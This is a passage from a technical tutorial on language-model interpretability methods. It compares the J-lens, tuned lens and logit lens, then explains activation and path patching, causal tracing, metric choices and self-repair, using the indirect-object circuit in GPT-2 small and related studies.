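The gap between 59% and 5% partly follows from the definition of J-lens vectors as the directions that most affect which tokens the model produces. Removing them from a concept vector removes much of its effect on the words the model outputs. The multi-step questions are a better test because the swapped word is not the answer. Across 90 of these questions, swapping the J-space component of an intermediate concept such as "China" gave the answer for its replacement in 61% of trials, compared with 28% for swapping the remainder. When Gurnee and colleagues also held the concept's J-lens coordinates at their original values, the remainder's success rate fell to 6%, so most of its effect had depended on later layers writing the concept back into J-lens directions.

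Swaps of the intermediate concept took effect about 17% earlier in the network than swaps of the answer, which suggests that the model first uses the concept and then derives the answer. This weakens the objection that the "spider" vector contains a little of "8", so that a swap inserts the new answer directly.

The swaps work better on some subjects than others. Gurnee and colleagues tried 192 swaps, each replacing one country, month, animal or number with another, across 16 kinds of question. The expected answer came first in 76 cases, or 101 when the swap strength was doubled. At normal strength, country swaps succeeded in 42 of 48 cases and number swaps in none. The failures mostly involved concepts that were already weak in the lens, so it is worth checking that a concept has a strong reading before trying to swap it.

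### Three lenses on the same prompts

Gurnee and colleagues claim that the tuned lens tends to skip ahead to the answer because its training objective rewards any signal that predicts the output, whether or not the model uses that signal. In one of their examples, the model has to identify Mars before it can answer "red". The J-lens showed "color", then "Mars", then "red". The logit lens showed only fragments such as "vah" and "valea" in earlier layers, then "Mars" and "red" in later ones. The tuned lens ranked "red" first from 38% of the model's depth onward.

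They also assembled six sets of prompts, each with a known intermediate word that appeared in neither the prompt nor the model's next output. A lens scored well if it ranked this word highly at any layer. The J-lens came first on all six sets. Its lead over the logit lens was modest on multi-step questions and word associations but substantial on translation, arithmetic, rhymes and misspelled words. The tuned lens came last overall and found almost none of the intermediate words in the association and rhyme sets.

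The readings changed with depth in Claude Sonnet 4.5 roughly as follows.

| Share of the layers passed | Logit lens | Tuned lens | J-lens |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0–33% | Noise | Mostly a constant guess | Noise |
| 38–58% | Mostly noise | Likely output | Intermediate concepts appear |
| 62–92% | Intermediate concepts appear | Likely output | Intermediate concepts |
| The last few layers | Next token | Next token | Next token |

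The J-lens thus improves on the logit lens mainly across about a fifth of the model's depth. A small outside test is consistent with this. *J-Space* (2026), a community article on the Hugging Face website, ran both lenses on Gemma 3 4B, an open-weight model with 34 layers, with the prompt "FACT: the animal that spins webs has". The logit lens showed "spider" only after layer 26, whereas the J-lens ranked "spiders" first at layers 22–24. The test used only one prompt, but anyone can repeat it.

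When Gurnee and colleagues scored the lenses on predicting the model's next token, the order was reversed. The tuned lens was best at every depth, and the J-lens had a higher KL divergence than even the logit lens through most of the network. The divergence curve helps to judge a logit lens, but researchers who used it to judge a J-lens would reject a good one. A better check for an unfamiliar model is to write a few dozen questions that it answers correctly and that have a known intermediate step, then count how often the lens ranks that step near the top.

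### Is the correlational objective to blame?

In the comparisons, the tuned lens clearly shows outputs where the J-lens shows intermediate steps, but the comparisons don't isolate the reason because the lenses differ in several ways. Unlike the J-lens, the tuned lens has an offset and is fitted only to next-token predictions. The J-lens also includes effects on later tokens. This last difference is probably not decisive, because Gurnee and colleagues report similar results for a version of the J-lens restricted to the current position.

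A small calculation shows how a correlational objective could cause skipping. Let $h$ be a number in the residual stream at one position and $z$ a number at another position. Suppose the final output is $z$, which a late attention head will fetch, and that across ordinary text $z = 0.8h$ plus independent noise. The best linear prediction of the output from $h$ has a slope of 0.8. But changing $h$ with $z$ fixed doesn't change the output, so the Jacobian is 0. A lens trained to predict the output would therefore show the answer at a layer that neither contains it nor supplies it.

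Yan, Ding and colleagues (2026), in *Short Horizons and Sparse Concepts*, show that prediction and sensitivity do not always come apart. Suppose a function $f$ turns the activation into the final vector, and the activations follow a Gaussian distribution. An identity due to the statistician Charles Stein then gives

$$\mathbb{E}\left[\frac{\partial f}{\partial h}\right] = \mathrm{Cov}\big(f(h), h\big)\,\mathrm{Cov}(h)^{-1}$$

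The left side is the average Jacobian, and the right side is the slope of the best least-squares prediction. Under these conditions, a least-squares fit to the final vector, which uses only correlations, would produce the same matrix as the J-lens.

Neither condition holds exactly in a language model. In the calculation with $h$ and $z$, the output depends on more than $h$, so the identity does not equate the two slopes even if both numbers are Gaussian. A transformer's final vector likewise depends on other positions, through attention. The slopes can also differ when $h$ is not Gaussian. If $f(h) = h^3$ and $h$ is always either 1 or −1, the best-fitting slope is 1 but the average derivative is 3. In *External commentary on Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* (Dehaene, Naccache and colleagues, 2026), the neuroscientists Dehaene and Naccache remark that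 J-space activations are strongly non-Gaussian, with sharp spikes. Yan and colleagues found that the resulting errors in Qwen3-8B are smaller in layers closer to the output, which may help explain why the J-lens fails in early layers.

Gurnee and colleagues provide a more direct test of their own claim with their template lens, which uses no Jacobians, though they present it for another purpose. They had Claude write passages that each of about 12,700 common words would naturally continue. For each word, they averaged the model's activations at the end of its passages, subtracted the average for all other words, and corrected for the correlations between dimensions. The result is a purely correlational direction for each word. For single-token words, the template lens found and swapped intermediate concepts about as well as the J-lens, slightly better on some measures and slightly worse on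 others. Like the tuned lens, it sometimes skipped to the answer in early layers. A correlational fit therefore seems to make skipping more likely without preventing a lens from finding intermediate steps. Much of the tuned lens's remaining tendency to skip probably comes from its training target, the model's next-token distribution.

### What dominates the average

The single matrix $J_\ell$ also does not show which positions contributed to it. Yan and colleagues computed the squared size of the Jacobian for every pair of positions and found that a small share of pairs accounts for most of the total, especially in later layers. Large values occurred mainly between a position and itself or its near neighbours, and at a few positions that influence many others or are influenced by many. They conclude that the J-lens mostly reads predictions of the next few tokens plus a small number of key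 concepts.

Squaring exaggerates this concentration, however, and the J-lens averages the matrices without squaring them. If one pair has a Jacobian of size 10 and nine pairs have size 1, the large one accounts for 92% of the squared total but only 53% of the plain total. Yan and colleagues report that fitting the lens on only the 10–20% of positions with the largest values makes it noticeably better at finding intermediate concepts. They describe the work as unfinished, so it makes sense to try the filter after the standard version and keep it only if it does better on questions whose intermediate steps are known.

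### Reading a layer and choosing one to change

A lens that shows a word at an earlier layer does not necessarily identify a better layer for an intervention. *Predicting Where Steering Vectors Succeed* (Billa, 2026) tested whether the plain logit lens predicts where steering works. For each layer, it measured how often the lens ranked the correct token first and how much adding a difference-in-means vector raised the probability of a target answer. Across 24 pairs of concepts with matched prompts, the lens's best accuracy predicted how strongly steering could work, with rank correlations of 0.86 to 0.91 in five models. Within a single concept, the lens's accuracy also predicted which layers worked, though part of that correlation arises because both accuracy and the steering effect rise with depth.

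On Gemma-2-2B, the logit lens had zero accuracy through layer 15 on all five of Billa's main tasks. Steering had no effect at the middle layer but worked in late layers. The tuned lens showed the answers two to five layers before the logit lens did. In those extra layers, the measure that tracks steering is still near zero, so an early tuned-lens reading is a poor reason to steer there.

These results are compatible with Nadaf's finding that a vector can work at layer 4 while the lens shows nothing, because the two studies used different kinds of vector. Nadaf's vectors set a task, such as naming capitals, which later layers carry out. Billa's push towards one particular answer, and the logit lens is a reasonable guide for vectors of that kind. In *Interpreting Language Model Hidden States at Scale*, Pettyjohn, Sakarvadia and colleagues (2026) placed trained lenses throughout a model and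 similarly found that the components where a behaviour was most visible were not always those where an intervention changed it most.

### What fitting costs

A full tuned lens has $d^2 + d$ trained parameters per layer, where $d$ is the width of the residual stream. For a model with 32 layers and a width of 4,096, the total is about 537 million. The J-lens has the same number of matrix entries, which take up roughly 1.1 GB at two bytes each. Once fitted, both lenses need only one additional matrix multiplication per reading.

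The J-lens requires 4,096 backward passes for each text at that width, or about 4.1 million for 1,000 texts, although software can process many at once. That many texts may be unnecessary, since Gurnee and colleagues found that 10 were enough for the J-lens to beat both other lenses on Claude Sonnet 4.5, and that more brought modest gains. A sensible start is therefore to fit on 10 texts, which would take about 41,000 passes, check the result on known questions, and add more texts only if the readings are noisy.

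For the tuned lens, the memory needed during training is often the bigger problem, because training compares two distributions over the entire vocabulary at every token. Pettyjohn and colleagues reduce it by comparing the distributions only on the model's most probable tokens. With 256 tokens on GPT-2 small, peak memory fell from 16.3 GB to 4.7 GB, and the divergence at the final layer rose from 0.043 to 0.054. They also replace the full matrix with the identity plus a product of two thin matrices, which have $2dr$ entries for width $d$ and rank $r$. With a width of 4,096 and a rank of 64, this cuts the number of trained parameters by about 97%.

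These savings let them train 482 lenses on the 70-billion-parameter Llama 3.3, covering six points in every layer. On GPT-2 small, though, the thin version agreed with the full tuned lens on the top token in only 70% of readings, averaged over the layers. Their fidelity measures score a lens by its agreement with the model's output or with the full lens, so a thin lens may well skip intermediate steps as the full one does.

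### Words the lens misses

Like the logit lens, the J-lens can name only single tokens. It shows "phot" for a question that involves photosynthesis and "black" for a plan to commit blackmail. Fragments also fail in interventions. When asked the nationality of Swan Lake's composer, the model answered "Russian", and swapping the first fragments of "Tchaikovsky" and "Beethoven" did not change this. Swapping the two full names' template-lens vectors changed the answer to "German". The template lens worked about equally well for words of up to four tokens, but it needs a few hundred forward passes per word and a word list fixed in advance.

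The first third of the layers remains mostly unreadable. Gurnee and colleagues say they do not know whether these layers lack nameable concepts or store them in a form that the average Jacobian cannot translate. A first-order average is also least reliable there because it has to approximate the combined effect of the most later layers. Gurnee and colleagues cannot make sense of some readings even in the middle layers.

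A model can also use information that does not appear in the J-lens. Claude Sonnet 4.5 broke lines of text at the right width without any number appearing in the lens, though numbers did appear when it was asked how long a line was, which it answered correctly. In another test, the lens showed the name of a passage's language. Swapping "Spanish" for "French" made the model name Victor Hugo instead of García Márquez when asked for an author who wrote in that language, but it still continued the passage in fluent Spanish. An empty J-lens reading is therefore weak evidence that a model lacks some information, and information that does appear may not be what the task at hand depends on.

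### A dictionary without dictionary training

The J-lens vectors have the form of a dictionary. There are more of them than dimensions in the residual stream, and an algorithm can approximate an activation as a positive combination of a few of them. Gurnee and colleagues usually allow up to 25, and call the set of all such combinations the J-space. Each vector corresponds to a vocabulary token, which serves as its label, so nobody has to inspect texts to name the features. In this sense every linear lens provides a dictionary, including the logit lens, whose directions are the rows of the unembedding matrix.

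Unlike an SAE, which learns to reconstruct activations, the J-lens covers only a small part of each one. In Claude Sonnet 4.5, the J-lens vectors explained at most 10% of the variance beyond what an equal number of random directions explained. Related words tend to appear together, so 25 active vectors represent fewer than 25 separate ideas. Dehaene and Naccache estimate that there are about one or two coherent ideas per layer.

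Gurnee and colleagues also compared the J-lens with SAEs they had trained on the same model. After setting aside features that merely precede a particular word, they found that only about 15% of SAE features at the best layer pointed clearly towards a few J-lens vectors. Many of the others tracked syntax or bookkeeping, such as the first digit of a page range in a citation. J-lens vectors can be a starting point for finding which nameable concepts a model is working with, but finding such bookkeeping features requires a trained dictionary or a different method.

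Applying the J-lens to an SAE feature's direction, instead of to an activation, can also help label the feature. One feature responded to phrases such as "strictly positive" and "in the range of 0, 1", and the J-lens gave "limits", "Limit" and the Spanish fragment "lím". For the citation feature, the top tokens had nothing to do with page numbers. A label obtained this way needs checking against texts that activate the feature.

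## Testing causes with activation patching

Activation patching needs no directions, unlike the swap of "spider" for "ant", which used directions from a lens. It takes an activation from one run of the model, puts it into a run on a different prompt, and measures how the output changes, so the replacement is always a value the model produced.

### The procedure

For the sentence about Mary and John:

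1. State the behaviour as a choice between tokens. GPT-2 small continues "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to" with "Mary" rather than "John".
2. Build a partner prompt of the same length that changes the answer, here by turning the second "John" into "Mary".
3. Choose a metric, here the logit of "Mary" minus the logit of "John".
4. Run both prompts, save every activation, and record the metric for each.
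5. Run the corrupted prompt again, overwrite one activation with its saved clean value, and let the later layers compute as usual.
6. Normalise the result as (patched − corrupted) / (clean − corrupted).
7. Repeat for every layer and position of interest, over many pairs of prompts.

Suppose the average logit difference is 3.4 on the clean prompts and −3.0 on the corrupted ones, and that patching one head raises the corrupted value to −1.4. The score is

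$$\frac{-1.4-(-3.0)}{3.4-(-3.0)} = \frac{1.6}{6.4} = 0.25$$

Patching in the head's clean output therefore closes a quarter of the gap. A negative score means the patch pushed the model further towards the wrong name. Averaging the logit differences before dividing is safer, because otherwise a single pair with nearly equal clean and corrupted values can produce a very large score.

Heimersheim and Nanda advise patching the whole residual stream at each layer and position first, then patching single heads only where this has an effect. Some results of the first step are predictable, so they are a good test of the code. The two prompts differ only in the second name, so patching that position before the first layer turns the corrupted prompt into the clean one and must give a score of 1. Patching earlier positions must give exactly 0, because a token receives information only from itself and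 the tokens before it, which are identical in both prompts. Patching the last position, "to", after the last layer must also give 1. In between, the score falls at the changed name and rises at "to" in the layers where attention moves the relevant information.

### Restoring a behaviour and breaking it

The procedure above, called denoising, puts clean values into the corrupted run to test whether an activation is sufficient to restore the behaviour. Noising puts corrupted values into the clean run to test whether the clean activation is necessary for the behaviour. If noising a head lowers the logit difference from 3.4 to 1.8, the same formula gives 4.8/6.4 = 0.75, so the patch has removed a quarter of the gap.

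The two directions can give completely different results, as Heimersheim and Nanda show with two imaginary circuits. In both, components A and B feed component C, the only one that directly affects the output. Each component has the value 1 in the clean run and 0 in the corrupted run.

| Patch | A and B after the patch | If C = A AND B | If C = A OR B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clean A into the corrupted run | 1 and 0 | C = 0, no recovery | C = 1, full recovery |
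| Corrupted A into the clean run | 0 and 1 | C = 0, behaviour breaks | C = 1, no damage |

In the AND circuit, denoising A or B alone doesn't change the output, but noising either one does. The OR circuit shows the reverse. Patching C has an effect in either direction. A low score in one direction is therefore no reason to discard a component before trying the other. Real models contain both arrangements, including backup heads that take over when another head fails.

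Their example of the phrase "Nobel Peace Prize" shows why denoising tends to favour late components. An early head copies "Nobel" to the position of "Peace", and a later neuron responds to the combination by raising the logit of "Prize". When the corrupted prompt is random words, noising the head, the neuron or either word's embedding breaks the prediction, but denoising restores it only at the neuron. The neuron's clean value already reflects both words and the head's clean output, so patching it in restores "Prize" even though everything before it is still corrupted. A high denoising score at a late layer therefore doesn't mean that the earlier layers are unimportant.

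### The circuit in GPT-2 small

Ordinary patching has another limitation. A changed head affects everything after it, so its score does not distinguish a head that writes "Mary" into the output from one that tells a later head where to look. Wang and colleagues developed path patching to measure the effect of one head on one chosen receiver. Their corrupted prompts replaced the names with three unrelated ones, and the steps were as follows:

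1. Run the clean and corrupted prompts and save the activations.
2. Run the clean prompt with the sending head set to its corrupted value and every other head frozen at its clean value. Let the MLPs recompute.
3. Save the input that the receiver gets in this run.
4. Run the clean prompt once more, replace only the receiver's input with the saved one, and let everything after it compute normally.

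Freezing the other heads means the change can reach the receiver only directly or through MLPs. The fall in the logit difference in the last run then measures how much the behaviour depends on that route.

They started at the output and worked backwards, first taking the final residual stream at "to" as the receiver. Corrupting heads 9.6, 9.9 and 10.0 lowered the logit difference most. (Head 9.6 is head 6 of layer 9, both counted from zero.) These three heads are the Name Movers, which copy the name they attend to. Corrupting 10.7 and 11.10 raised the difference, so these two heads normally work against the right answer.

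Wang and colleagues next investigated why the Name Movers attend to "Mary". An attention head compares a query from the current position with keys from earlier positions, and copies values from positions where they match well. Using path patching into the Name Movers' queries, they found four heads in layers 7 and 8. When they corrupted these paths, the Name Movers attended more to the first "John". The four heads mostly attend to the second "John", so they then patched into the four heads' values and found earlier heads that detect the repetition.

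| Class | Heads | Role in the example |
|---|---|---|
| Duplicate Token | 0.1, 0.10, 3.0 | At the second "John", attend to the first one and signal that the name repeats |
| Previous Token | 2.2, 4.11 | Copy information about the first "John" to the following token |
| Induction | Four heads, including 5.5 | Use that information to locate the first "John" |
| S-Inhibition | 7.3, 7.9, 8.6, 8.10 | Carry the signal to "to" and turn the Name Movers away from "John" |
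| Name Mover | 9.6, 9.9, 10.0 | Attend to "Mary" and raise its logit |
| Negative Name Mover | 10.7, 11.10 | Attend to "Mary" and lower its logit |
| Backup Name Mover | Eight heads in layers 9–11 | Copy names mainly when the Name Movers are missing |

When Wang and colleagues replaced the output of every head outside this 26-head circuit with its average, the logit difference was 3.10, or 87% of the full model's 3.56. The circuit leaves out the MLPs, which they did not intervene on in these experiments. Removing any one MLP except the first did little harm, but removing all the later ones together left the model unable to do the task.

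Wang and colleagues also used patching to find out what the S-Inhibition heads pass on. The signal could be the repeated name ("avoid John") or its position ("avoid the second name in the list"). Prompts can change one without the other. "When John and Mary went to the store, John gave a drink to" keeps the repeated name but reverses the positions, while using new names in the original pattern changes the repeated name but keeps its position. They patched in the outputs of all four heads from six such sets of prompts and measured the logit difference on the original sentences.

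| Repeated name in the source prompt | Same position as the original | Reversed position |
|---|---|---|
| Same name | 3.55 | −0.99 |
| Random name | 2.45 | −1.96 |
| The other name | 1.77 | −3.16 |

The results roughly fit the sum $2.31\,P + 0.99\,T$, where $P$ is 1 for the original position and −1 for the reversed one, and $T$ is 1 for the same name, 0 for a random name and −1 for the other name. For the same name in the reversed position, the formula gives −1.32, while the measured value is −0.99. In this fit, the position matters more than twice as much as the name, although a person explaining the task would probably mention only the name.

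Goldowsky-Dill, MacLeod and colleagues (2023), in *Localizing Model Behavior with Path Patching*, extended the method to any set of routes. A two-layer network with a residual stream computes

$$G(x) = f_1\big(f_0(x) + x\big) + f_0(x) + x$$

The input $x$ appears four times, once for each route to the output. To test whether the route through both layers matters, a researcher replaces only the $x$ that goes through $f_0$ inside $f_1(f_0(x)+x)$ and leaves the other three unchanged. The researcher can also replace $x$ on every route that should be unimportant under a hypothesis and measure how much the output changes.

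They tried this on induction heads in a small two-layer model. These heads continue repeated sequences, so after "A B … A" they predict B. The simplest account of how they work, with three kinds of route, explained only 28.2% of their effect on the model's loss, where 0% means doing no better than assuming the heads do nothing. Adding routes through more first-layer heads raised this to 48.6%, which still left about half of the effect unexplained, even though the mechanism is well known.

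### Noise or a different word

Some prompts have no natural counterpart to compare them with. *Locating and Editing Factual Associations in GPT* (Meng, Bau and colleagues, 2022) avoids this problem with causal tracing, which corrupts a prompt by adding random noise to the embeddings of its subject. In "The Space Needle is in downtown", the noise hides "The Space Needle", and restoring clean activations shows which ones bring back the answer "Seattle".

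On 1,000 facts in GPT-2 XL (1.5 billion parameters), the noise lowered the average probability of the right answer by 18.6 percentage points. Restoring the residual stream at layer 15 on the last token of the subject recovered 8.7 points, nearly half. Restoring MLP outputs at that token recovered up to 6.6 points, compared with 1.6 for attention outputs. Meng and colleagues proposed that middle-layer MLPs recall facts about a subject when the model reaches the end of the subject's name.

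Zhang and Nanda tested how much this picture depends on the noise. They assembled 145 pairs of facts with equal numbers of tokens, such as the cities of the Eiffel Tower and the Kinkakuji Temple, and restored five neighbouring MLP layers at a time. With noise, the effect peaked clearly around layer 16. When they substituted the other subject instead of adding noise, the peak almost disappeared. Across different window sizes, noise gave peaks two to five times as high. But on addition and subtraction in GPT-J, replacing the numbers gave the sharper result, by a factor of up to four.

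Results on the names task suggest why noise and word replacement disagree. On clean sentences, the Name Movers place an average attention of 0.58 on the right name. When "Mary" replaces the second "John", the pattern stays the same but the names switch roles. Adding noise to the second "John" splits the attention, with 0.26 on one name and 0.21 on the other, which matches neither the clean sentences nor those with the word replaced. Restoring the S-Inhibition heads then recovers only 0.49 of the logit difference, compared with 1.04 after word replacement. A researcher who used noise would conclude that these heads account for about half of the effect, but the noise has also disrupted the Name Movers, which depend on them.

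Noise also made the results less stable on a task where GPT-2 small completes "The war lasted from the year 1745 to 17" with a later year. With noise, head 6.1 appeared harmful when Zhang and Nanda measured logit differences and helpful when they measured probabilities. For the logit difference, three of the five helpful heads were the same with noise and with replacement, although noise also flagged three harmful heads that replacement did not. Zhang and Nanda's description of the two sets of heads as mostly disjoint is therefore too strong for that metric.

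A matched replacement is therefore the better default. Noise is an option when no similar word has the right number of tokens, but its strength needs checking, because the model can still produce the right answer when the noise is slightly weaker than Meng and colleagues used.

The choice of word to replace matters at least as much. The table lists the heads whose scores, measured by logit difference, were more than two standard deviations from the average.

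| Change to the prompt | Helpful heads | Harmful heads |
|---|---|---|
| Second "John" becomes "Mary" | 5.5, 7.9, 8.6, 8.10, 9.9 | 10.7, 11.10 |
| Noise on the second "John" | 3.0, 5.5, 7.9, 8.6, 8.10, 9.9 | 10.7, 11.10 |
| "Mary" and the first "John" become unrelated names | 9.6, 9.9, 10.0 | 10.7, 11.10 |

Patching with the second name changed finds three of the four S-Inhibition heads but misses two Name Movers. Patching with the first two names changed finds all the Name Movers and no S-Inhibition heads. This corrupted prompt doesn't contain "Mary", so redirecting the Name Movers' attention cannot retrieve it, and only heads that carry the name itself can restore the answer. The two replacements together find 9 of the circuit's 26 heads. When using ordinary patching on a new model, trying several partner prompts can find more heads, but the list will probably still be incomplete.

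### Probability or logit difference

Probability hides harmful heads, even though it seems a more natural measure than the logit difference. When the second "John" in the prompt is replaced with "Mary", GPT-2 small gives the original answer an average probability of only 0.03. Since no patch can push a probability below zero, the lowest possible score is −0.03, barely past the detection threshold of −0.027. Head 11.10 scored −0.022, so Zhang and Nanda would have missed it with this metric. The logit difference has no such floor, and it revealed the head under the same corruption.

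The same contribution to the logits can also change probability by different amounts, depending on what the rest of the model is doing. Suppose there are only two possible tokens and a component adds 2 to the logit difference in favor of the right answer. If the difference starts at −1, the right answer's probability rises from 27% to 73%, but if it starts at 4, the probability rises by less than two percentage points. Accuracy is even worse for finding components, because it changes only when a patch changes whether the right token ranks first.

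This can change where a behaviour seems to happen. In the experiments on facts, Zhang and Nanda compared the effects at the subject's last token with those at its middle tokens. With word replacement, the effects at the last token were 4.33 times as large when measured by probability, but 1.22 times as large when measured by logit difference. With noise, the ratios were 1.74 and 0.77, so the middle tokens had larger effects on logit difference. The special role that Meng and colleagues give the last token therefore depends partly on their choice of metric.

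A patch that simply damages the model can raise the logit difference, because the corrupted model strongly prefers the wrong name. If the patch only makes the model indifferent between the names, it can score 0.5 without restoring anything. Heimersheim and Nanda recommend checking the two tokens separately. If the logit or log-probability of "Mary" has not risen, the patch has only suppressed "John". When no single wrong answer makes sense, the KL divergence from the clean output is an alternative, though it also includes changes unrelated to the task.

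All these metrics come from the same forward pass, so there is little reason to compute only one.

### Single layers or windows

Meng and colleagues restored several neighbouring MLP layers at once, so each peak in their plots measures the combined effect of that window of layers. Zhang and Nanda compared this with patching each layer separately and adding up the scores. For windows of 3, 5 and 10 layers, the joint patch gave peaks 1.40, 1.75 and 1.59 times as high as the summed scores. The single-layer results showed only a weak peak at layer 15.

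The gap can arise even when both methods are correct. If two layers form an AND circuit, restoring each one alone scores 0 and restoring both scores 1, so the sum misses the joint effect. In an OR circuit, the sum is twice the joint effect, because restoring either layer alone already scores 1. A window that scores well above the sum therefore suggests that its layers depend on one another. A joint patch also stops corrupted information from entering between the restored layers. Single layers are the better place to start, because a large effect there is easier to locate. If they show little, a window can reveal a joint effect, but it doesn't show which layer inside it is responsible.

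### The same task in newer models

GPT-2 small is an old model, so its circuit is best treated as a well-documented historical case. Wang and colleagues already saw differences in GPT-2 medium. A small set of heads also acted directly on the output, but not all of them attended to the two names. *Investigating the Indirect Object Identification circuit in Mamba* (2024) studied the same task in a non-transformer architecture that has no attention heads.

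*Pattern Selectivity is Not Task-Causal Structure* (2026) examined three models of roughly a billion parameters, including OLMo 1B and OLMoE 1B-7B. It selected heads by their attention patterns and then ablated them. In OLMo 1B, late heads that attend to the subject mattered most. In OLMoE 1B-7B, the heads resembling Name Movers determined which token came first, while those resembling S-Inhibition heads affected its margin. In another of the models, ablating the apparent Name Movers alone raised accuracy by 7 points, but ablating them together with the S-Inhibition heads lowered it by 53 points. A familiar attention pattern is a reason to test a head in a new model, but it does not show that the head has the same role.

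Even within one model, a circuit may not work on other wordings of the task. *Data-driven Circuit Discovery for Interpretability of Language Models* (2026) studied the task in Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct and Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct. In the Qwen model, a circuit found on sentences that order the names as in the running example scored 0.96 on those sentences but 0.67 on versions with three people.

Models may be more alike below the level of heads. Schiffman (2026), in *Transformers Converge to Invariant Algorithmic Cores*, looked for small sets of directions that vary strongly between prompts and affect the output. In Llama 3.1 8B, Gemma 2 9B, Qwen2.5 32B and three sizes of GPT-2, the information for the names task passed through such a set at two places in the network. A linear map linked the two places, and it transferred between model families. If this holds up, the heads found in one model are a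 poor guide to those in another, but the information that passes between heads may be similar across models.

Path patching works on larger models. *Function Induction and Task Generalization* (2025) applied it to Llama 3 8B, which has 1,024 heads, and to Mistral 7B. The task was addition, with examples whose answers were all one too high. The paper found the same three classes of heads in both models. Patching GPT-2 small now takes little compute. *From Correlation to Cause* (2026) located the three Name Movers and head 10.7 by ordinary patching in about seven minutes on a CPU. Finding good partner prompts and working out what the heads do still take much longer.

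### What a good result supports

Giving the four S-Inhibition heads the outputs they have when the other person hands over the drink changes the average logit difference from 3.55 to −3.16 on sentences built from these templates. This supports a causal claim, but only for these prompts, this contrast and this metric.

A circuit found with activation patching can fail to describe what the model does on slightly different prompts. Wang and colleagues added a sentence repeating the correct name, such as "Mary had a good day", just before the clause in which John hands over the milk. GPT-2 small then gave "John" a higher probability than "Mary" in 23.4% of cases, up from 0.7%. When the added sentence mentioned "John" instead, the figure was 0.4%, so the extra length did not cause the errors. This result supports the claim that the model relies on detecting repeated names. But the S-Inhibition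 heads also attended to the second "Mary", which the circuit does not describe because the original sentences never repeat that name.

The choice of prompts also limits what patching can find, because patching cannot detect a component that does the same thing in both runs. In an example from Heimersheim and Nanda, patching between a prompt about the country Angela Merkel leads and one about the country Joe Biden leads cannot find a component that prepares the model to name a country.

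A successful patch also does not show what the activation represents, which Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues treat as a separate question from localisation. Wang and colleagues patched from six sets of prompts and still did not know exactly how the S-Inhibition heads encode the position. The encoding seems to be relative, because a longer opening before the first name did not change the logit difference.

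## Checking whether a patching result can be trusted

The Backup Name Movers in GPT-2 small copy names mainly when the Name Movers are missing. Ablating the Name Movers therefore makes them look less important than they are in the intact model. Other problems instead produce a high score for something the model does not normally use.

### Later components that compensate

Suppose a head adds 2.0 to the logit difference, but replacing its output with one from an unrelated prompt lowers the difference by only 0.6. Later components must have supplied the other 1.4. Rushing and Nanda (2024), in *Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models*, define this compensation as

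$$\text{self-repair} = \Delta\text{logit} - \Delta\text{DE}$$

where $\Delta\text{logit}$ is the measured change in the output and $\Delta\text{DE}$ is the change in what the head adds directly, which direct logit attribution measures. Here it is −0.6 − (−2.0) = 1.4. To find the source of the 1.4, compute every component's direct contribution in both runs:

| Component | Normal run | Head A ablated | Change |
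|---|---|---|---|
| Head A | 2.0 | 0.0 | −2.0 |
| Head B | 0.1 | 1.0 | +0.9 |
| Head C | −1.0 | −0.5 | +0.5 |
| Everything else | 2.4 | 2.4 | 0.0 |
| Logit difference | 3.5 | 2.9 | −0.6 |

Head B is a backup that partly replaces head A. Head C pushes the output toward the wrong name, but less strongly once head A is removed. *Copy Suppression* (2023) measured such contributions in the names task with all three Name Movers ablated. The two Negative Name Movers explained 39% of the self-repair, so a large part of the compensation in that circuit comes from weaker opposition, in addition to the copying by the Backup Name Movers.

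The distinction affects how to interpret the head's value of 2.0. If a later neuron always cancels 70% of what a head writes, removing the head also removes the cancellation, so the output changes by only 30% of the head's direct effect. The change is small because the head's net contribution was already small, not because another component replaced it. Direct logit attribution overstated that contribution.

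In *The Hydra Effect*, McGrath, Rahtz and colleagues (2023) found both kinds of compensation in a 7-billion-parameter model from Google DeepMind's Chinchilla family. They ablated one layer at a time on 1,209 factual prompts. Because an ablation can also disrupt later layers, they expected it to lower the top token's logit by more than the layer's direct effect, but it usually lowered it by less. In one example, ablating attention layer 18 raised the contribution of attention layer 20, while late MLPs that normally lower the top token's logit lowered it less. At middle layers, such responses together restored about 70% of the drop in the logit. Wang and colleagues had suspected that backup heads come from dropout, a training method that randomly disables parts of the network, but this model was trained without it.

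Rushing and Nanda found self-repair for single heads too, on ordinary text and in several model families. The amount of self-repair varied greatly from one token to the next, even for the same head. Sometimes it exceeded the head's original effect, so removing a helpful head raised the correct token's logit. An ablation score therefore can't be corrected by a standard factor.

Some self-repair involves no head or MLP at all, because the final normalisation amplifies what is left after an ablation. For a head whose output goes only to the final residual stream, Rushing and Nanda derive

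$$\Delta\text{logit} = \left(\frac{S}{S'} - 1\right)\text{logit} + \frac{S}{S'}\,\Delta\text{DE}$$

where $S$ and $S'$ are the normalisation's scale before and after the ablation. Take a token with a logit of 15 and a head that contributes 0.5 of it. If the scale falls so that $S/S' = 1.02$, the logit changes by 0.30 − 0.51 = −0.21, and a 2% change in scale has hidden more than half of the head's effect. The logit difference suffers less because it is a smaller number. With a difference of 3.5 and the same contribution of 0.5, the change is 0.07 − 0.51 = −0.44.

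Averaged over many layers, the normalisation made up for about 30% of a head's direct effect, which Rushing and Nanda treat as a rough indication. They also give 30% as a share of the self-repair, which is a different quantity. The result also depends on the replacement value. For one head in Pythia-160M, on the tokens where it contributed most, the ratio $S/S'$ was above 1 on 91% of tokens with a resampled value, 99% with an average and 100% with zeros.

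The simplest check is to report each head's direct effect next to its ablation effect. If the direct effect is much larger, the next step is to ablate the head again with all later components and the final scale frozen at their normal values. In the example, the drop should return to 2.0. A further check is to ablate the suspected backup along with the head. Removing head B alone causes a drop of 0.1, but removing A and B together causes a drop of 1.6 if nothing else changes, far more than the sum of the separate drops.

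Partial self-repair is often tolerable when mapping a circuit. Rushing and Nanda point out that a few components usually matter much more than the rest, so an important head still stands out after losing a large fraction of its score. But borderline heads may fall on the wrong side of the cut-off, and a head whose effect is fully repaired does not show up in the results.

### Tracing a fact and editing it

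Meng and colleagues used causal tracing to choose which MLP layer to change in ROME, their method for editing facts. ROME adds a rank-one matrix to the layer's output weights so that the model gives a new answer, for example that the Space Needle is in Rome. In *Does Localization Inform Editing?*, Hase, Bansal and colleagues (2023) tested whether tracing is a good guide to where to edit individual facts. They took 652 facts that the 6-billion-parameter model GPT-J got right, traced each one through the layers, and edited it at several layers. They scored each edit by the rise in the false answer's probability as a share of the largest possible rise.

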